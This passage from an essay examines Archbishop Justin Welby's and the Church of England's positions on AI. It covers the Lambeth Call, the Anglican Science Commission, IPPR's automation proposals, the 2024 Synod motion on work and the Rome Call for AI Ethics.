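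This seems right, but it changes his advice from "tame it" to "don't build it until you know how". Companies competing for profit, and governments competing for military advantage, have strong reasons to ignore the revised advice. Anglican Communion News Service reported that two bishops raised part of this problem in June 2026. Croft told the Lords that the primary risk of AI at present was that companies were developing it mainly for profit. Andrew Doyle, the Episcopal Bishop of Texas, warned of powerful institutions "easily taking on a life of their own". He was talking about companies, but if nobody can restrain them, it helps little that they could have tamed their machines.

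### The Science Commission and the silence of 2024

At Lambeth, Welby proposed a "fully funded" science and technology network for the whole Anglican Communion, so that church schools and universities could train people to contribute to ethical debate. Croft chaired the group that drafted the Lambeth Call on Science and Faith, which listed "the careless use of new technologies" among the dangers of the coming decade, according to Church Times' *Lambeth 2022* (2022). The document called for every province to appoint a lead bishop for science and start its own dialogue between scientists and church leaders, and for every seminary to engage with science. Croft was more specific when he spoke to the bishops, listing the spread of AI, "particularly its weaponization", among the world's challenges, according to Lambeth Conference's *Church must learn to ‘speak confidently and courageously’ on science*.

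Most bishops seem to have wanted help with subjects other than AI. About 35 delegates came to a seminar on the Call, which covered cosmology, Covid-19, agriculture and gender-based violence. When the organisers sorted the delegates' priorities, the largest group concerned teaching and nurturing new believers.

The conference also launched the Anglican Communion Science Commission, with Croft and Thabo Makgoba, the Archbishop of Cape Town, as its first co-chairs. The Anglican Communion now lists the co-chairs as Kwamena Sagoe, a priest and virologist at the University of Ghana, and Matt Brain, the Bishop of Bendigo in Australia. It lists Briggs as project director and describes AI as a key focus of the commission.

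So far the Commission's work on AI has been mostly educational. In July 2026 it began a presentation to the Anglican Consultative Council, a representative body of the Communion, with an AI-generated reading based on Matthew's Gospel. Briggs then told the delegates that anyone using a smartphone was using AI, and added, "you're being used by AI" (Anglican Communion News Service, *Anglican Communion Science Commission explores the relationship between faith and science*, 2026).

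In October the Commission met in Virginia, with a session on AI in the programme, and announced grants for four projects led by young Anglicans. Two concern AI, according to Anglican Communion News Service's *Anglican Communion Science Commission gathers to strengthen links* (2026). One will hold discussions among young adults in Calgary, and the other, in Jamaica, aims to set the terms on which the island's religious traditions "enter artificial intelligence", beginning with Revival, a tradition with African and Christian roots. The Jamaican project is small, but it comes closest to Welby's worry about empires because it concerns who decides what AI developers may do with a community's inheritance.

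In *General Synod*, his address that February, Welby (2024) took Psalm 56 as his text and spoke about suffering, enemies and fear, with the wars in Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of Congo among his examples. He did not mention AI, but he told the members that the leaders of the Anglican churches would meet in Rome at the end of April. He signed the Rome Call there.

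## Automation, work and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call was the second programme on AI and work that Welby backed. The first came from a commission on the British economy, which wanted the country to automate faster and share the proceeds. But the Call's promoters oppose using AI to gradually replace workers. Welby does not seem to have explained how the two positions are compatible.

### Automate faster and share the gains

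Welby joined the Commission on Economic Justice when the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank in London, launched it five months after the Brexit referendum (IPPR, 2016). The other members included business leaders, trade unionists and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

The commission published *Managing automation*, an IPPR discussion paper by Mathew Lawrence, Carys Roberts and Loren King, on 28 December 2017, twenty days after Welby's Lords debate on education. It argued that machines would change most jobs but leave plenty of work for people.

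Suppose a machine lets a factory make the same number of shirts with half the staff, so that shirts get cheaper. If customers then buy twice as many, everyone can keep their jobs. If they buy only a few more, some workers lose theirs. The economists David Autor and Anna Salomons found that the second outcome was more common. When productivity in a sector rose by 1%, people bought only about 0.5% more of what it produced. But they spent the money they saved on other things, such as meals out, and the businesses that sold those things hired more staff. Across the whole economy, the new jobs slightly outnumbered the lost ones.

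The authors knew this might not last. Autor and Salomons had also found that in the 2000s the losses were larger and the gains elsewhere smaller. The authors accepted that mass joblessness would follow if automation spread everywhere, people ran out of things they wanted to buy, and nobody chose to work shorter hours. They thought this unlikely, partly because people would still want human company and care, and because humans still outperformed machines at creative work, planning and decisions. The second reason is weaker now that AI systems do a good deal of that work. The first has held up better, but the trades where customers insist on a human being seem unlikely to employ everyone.

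IPPR's main worry was who would get the money from automation. It calculated that jobs with the technical potential for automation carried £290 billion a year in wages, a third of all earnings in the UK. *Greater inequality not mass job losses most likely outcome of automation* (2017) explains that IPPR reached this figure by multiplying each occupation's total pay by the estimated probability that computers could do the work. The figure measures how much pay is exposed to automation, and IPPR expected the eventual shift from wages to profits to be smaller. Low-paid jobs had five times the technical potential for automation of high-paid ones. If a growing part of national income comes from machines, most of it will go to the people who own them, and the wealthiest tenth of households owned about 77% of all shares.

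Lawrence, Roberts and King wanted to speed up automation because they thought Britain had too few robots and that its low productivity was holding down wages. They estimated that faster automation could add 10% to GDP by 2030. They proposed a public body, Productivity UK, to help firms adopt new technology, and a £2,000 retraining allowance for workers with few qualifications who lost their jobs. They also proposed a Citizens' Wealth Fund, which would own shares and other assets on the public's behalf and pay everyone a dividend, and an authority for the ethical use of robotics and AI, modelled on the regulator that oversees fertility clinics and embryo research.

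### How much of this Welby endorsed

The paper can't be taken as Welby's own view, because the commission's discussion papers "reflect only the views of their named authors", according to the standard note in IPPR's *Unfair and In Need of Reform* (2018). The final report, IPPR's *Prosperity and Justice* (2018), is closer to a statement of his views. The commissioners agreed with its "broad thrust", though not with every word, and they served as individuals, so the report did not commit the Church of England to its conclusions. Welby publicly supported it, calling it "our report" in a statement quoted in Church Times' *Welby backs call for ‘purposeful and active state’* (2018) and defending its tax proposals in the *Daily Mail*.

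The final report keeps most of the earlier argument. Britain had 71 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 309 in Germany, and the commission wanted "managed automation" to close the gap. Government would help firms adopt new technology, unions would negotiate over how they used it, and a Technology Displacement Fund would retrain people who lost their jobs. Spreading the ownership of capital would stop the gains from going to only a few people. This was one of the report's five basic shifts in policy, so it was surely part of the broad thrust that Welby accepted.

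Spencer and Slater (2020), in *No automation please, we're British*, doubted that Britain could get these gains without deeper reform. Where wages are low, firms have little reason to invest in machines, and those they do buy may save them little. A self-checkout till, for instance, removes a cashier but leaves the customer to do the scanning, and the shop saves too little to create many jobs elsewhere. The commission had seen part of this problem, and wanted a higher minimum wage and stronger unions as well as more robots. But a government that subsidised robots before raising wages might get the job losses without much of the growth.

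A week after the final report came out, Welby addressed the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, and sounded much warier of technology. "We embrace automation and risk losing human dignity," he said. He called the gig economy and zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, "the reincarnation of an ancient evil" (Diocese of Sodor and Man, *Archbishop of Canterbury's speech at the TUC*). He was thinking of the Liverpool docks, where men once did not know from day to day whether they could feed their families. He also attacked Amazon for paying almost no tax while taxpayers topped up its workers' wages. Newspapers soon pointed out that the Church of England held Amazon shares and that some cathedrals used zero-hours contracts.

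Welby proposed unions in the gig economy and in "industries being automated" to negotiate through the change. This fits the commission's plan well, but it also assumes that machines will take over only some tasks. A union can bargain because the employer needs its members to work. Warehouse staff who work alongside robots can stop the warehouse by going on strike, but the owner loses nothing from a strike if the robots can run it alone.

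### The Synod's motion on work

The General Synod debated the subject on 24 February 2024, on a motion from the Diocese of Oxford. Croft, who introduced it, described the poorly paid people in developing countries who label data for chatbots, and the surveillance built into workplace software. A paper from his office took a more pessimistic view than IPPR had, warning that AI threatened to eliminate more jobs than it replaced, according to Church Times' *Bishop warns about the working realities of an AI future* (2024).

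Welby himself moved the amendment that brought the Rome Call into the motion. He told members that science and technology were a lion that "can and must be tamed", and that "the pace of change is startling". Church of England (2024) printed the final text, in which the Synod agreed to:

- declare that purposeful work, "whether paid or unpaid", has dignity and helps people to flourish;
- endorse the Rome Call;
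- commend the five principles of Fairwork, a project that rates gig-economy platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation;
- encourage parishes and other church bodies to pay at least the living wage and to have regard for dignity at work;
- ask the Faith and Order Commission, which advises on doctrine, and the Mission and Public Affairs Committee what fair work requires in the fourth industrial revolution, how the changes affect women, and whether ideas such as a basic income could help.

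Members passed the motion overwhelmingly on a show of hands. Unlike Welby's remarks to the Synod in 2020, the endorsement of the Rome Call therefore became the Synod's declared position. The motion required little, since the living wage clause only encourages parishes and the last clause requests advice on a huge range of subjects. The Synod's Secretary General had already noted how large the field was in the Church of England's *The Future of Work* (2024) and proposed a way to give members some theological reflections within a workable time.

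The main follow-up seems to have been an issue of *Crucible*, a journal of Christian social ethics. In it, Kathryn Pritchard, one of the journal's editors, took up the question about women, arguing that AI systems may reproduce the invisibility of women's work if the data used to build them leaves that work out. Simon Cross wrote about the gig economy, and Becky Plummer, a parliamentary researcher for two bishops, argued that people without meaningful work risk losing a sense of purpose and belonging. Christian Today's *Church leaders urge national debate on AI’s impact on work and dignity* presents the journal issue as a call for a national conversation. The Faith and Order Commission does not appear to have produced its own report by late 2026.

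### What signing the Rome Call involves

Welby signed the Call in Rome nine weeks after the Synod vote. Diocese of Oxford described his signature as the final stage of the pledge in its motion. Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had signed at the launch, and Cisco joined later. Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles:

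- **Transparency:** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** everyone should be able to benefit.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and use AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** systems must not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** they must work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** they must be secure and respect users' privacy.

In the 2020 text, the sponsors expressed only a "desire to work together" on these principles. In Rome Call's *The call*, which is firmer, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them. Under the conditions in Rome Call's *Join Us*, organisations that endorse the Call must also make concrete commitments, promote the principles in their own field and report on what they have done. In return, they join a network and get publicity on the website. The conditions include no inspections or penalties.

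### Welby's statement

The first of four main claims in Welby's statement on signing is that AI must "seek to protect, preserve and cherish" human dignity. He probably meant that the people who build and use AI should protect dignity, although his words literally ask this of the machine, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a machine cherishes people. This principle would rule out, for example, a warehouse system that dismisses slow workers without a manager looking at their cases. It gives less guidance to a manager who looks at each case carefully and then dismisses the same people.

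He then said that the advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers", or of any one part of the human race. The law allows such ownership, so this is a moral claim, and it has a long Christian history. Catholic teaching defends private property but holds that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, so owners have duties to people who own nothing. John Paul II extended this to knowledge and technology in 1991. On this view, a company that owns an AI model must share some of the benefits.

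Welby is less clear about what everyone else should get. He might mean the use of AI, a share of the income from it, or a say in how companies develop it. His next sentence, that the advances "must be for all people everywhere", suggests he mainly means use, and by that measure the world of late 2026 does fairly well. More than a billion people use AI. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, but Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, which is Chinese, was only about three months behind them. The companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

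Income and control are much more concentrated. A Citizens' Wealth Fund could in principle spread the income by buying shares in an AI company and passing on the dividends, but it might do nothing to spread control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that, in the structure Anthropic set out when it filed to go public, a single share held through its founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. The public could own a large part of such a company and still have no real say in what it builds. It is also not obvious that control should always be spread as widely as possible, since a model that anyone can download is available to the militias Welby worried about in 2022.

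Welby's third claim was that AI must serve the climate and sustainable development. AI can help farmers and engineers, but the data centres that run it use a great deal of electricity, so developers would have to account for that electricity as well as the benefits they promise. He did not say how to weigh one against the other.

Finally, he said that much of how we understand AI "comes down to how we understand the nature of being human". This is true of some questions. For example, whether an old man loses anything when a robot replaces his carer depends partly on whether care is a set of tasks or a relationship. But whether an AI system will follow its operators' instructions depends mostly on the system.

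### Whether sharing the gains is enough

Welby's statement doesn't mention jobs. The line about resisting "the gradual replacement of people in the workplace" comes from the press release that Rome Call issued with it. Other versions are weaker. In the 2020 text, the sponsors wanted technology to support human beings "rather than gradually" replace them, but didn't refer specifically to employment. *The call* asks only that replacing workers should not be AI's "sole goal". Hardly any company would fail that test, because companies replace workers to save money or raise output.

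The weakest wording does not conflict with IPPR's plan, but the strongest clearly does, because nobody can automate faster without replacing some people at some of their work. The commission's answer was to share the gains. If all £290 billion of exposed wages went to the owners of machines, and the state managed to collect it all and divide it equally among the UK's adults, of whom there were about 52 million in 2017, each would get about £5,600 a year. A call-centre worker who lost a £20,000 job would be £14,400 worse off, while a surgeon who kept hers would be £5,600 better off. Economic growth would increase the dividend, and IPPR expected most displaced workers to find other jobs. But an equal dividend would not make up the losses of the people whom machines replace. The Technology Displacement Fund matters more for them, and it works only if there are jobs to retrain for.

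Even if the dividend were large enough to replace her wage, the Synod's motion implies that she could still have lost something, because it treats purposeful work as part of a good life and not just as a source of income. But the motion includes work "whether paid or unpaid", so if she used her secure income to look after her grandchildren or run a youth club, it would count this as work of full dignity. Lewis pointed out in *Towards a Post-Work Economy* that paying out a wealth fund's income in cash gives people different freedoms from spending it on community projects. She might need some of both, with cash to live on and community spending to provide a building for the youth club.

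Sharing the gains could reconcile the two programmes, but only if the share is much larger than an equal split of today's exposed wages and people find unpaid work that others value. Neither programme includes a way to meet these conditions. Until someone finds one, there is a good case for resisting replacing workers in particular places, such as a town with one large employer, even if faster automation would benefit the country as a whole.

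### Whether voluntary principles change anything

When the Call appeared, Fortune (2020) noted that it might face the usual criticisms of AI ethics charters, that they are vague and impractical and generally lack any means of enforcement. Microsoft and IBM already belonged to another body with ethical principles, the Partnership on AI, which some critics accused of using its influence to weaken regulation. Two years earlier, Lawrence, Roberts and King had warned that without action, the ethical norms for AI would come from technology companies, "which are not accountable to society as a whole".

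The Rome Call is a voluntary code with no authority to enforce it. If a bank that had signed the Call refused someone a loan on the advice of an AI system and couldn't tell her why, it would have broken its promise, but she would have no one to enforce it. The authority proposed by IPPR could require the bank to give its reasons.

The Call's defenders can reply that its sponsors never offered it as a substitute for law. The 2020 text calls legal regulation "absolutely indispensable" in some cases and asks for new rules on facial recognition in particular. On the Call's first anniversary, FAO said it was fully committed to it, and Microsoft spoke of honouring its principles so that technology would continue to serve humanity. When Welby signed, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, made the more modest case that dialogue in a spirit of fraternity can lead to shared solutions.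 Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* describes the foundation that Pope Francis set up in 2021 to promote this work.

This answers the charge that the Call is meant to replace regulation, but it doesn't show that signing changes what a company does. Facial recognition is a rough test. In June 2020, less than four months after they signed, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law. Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. All three were responding to the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain their decisions better than the Call does.

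The Church of England doesn't build AI models, so its signature matters mostly for its conduct as an employer, a provider of schools and an investor. As a shareholder, it could ask technology companies what they have done to keep the six principles, and vote against directors who can't answer. That would give the Call a little of the force it lacks, at least in companies where outside shareholders can affect the outcome of votes.

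Pope Leo XIV addressed the same questions with more authority in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), which the Vatican published on 25 May 2026. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. He argued that technology is never neutral, that AI could reduce human dignity, and that people find purpose and fulfilment in work. This last point suggests that he would not think a dividend enough. He condemned the use of AI in warfare because it makes wars easier to start, and urged governments to regulate AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch and welcomed the Vatican's role as an informed critic.
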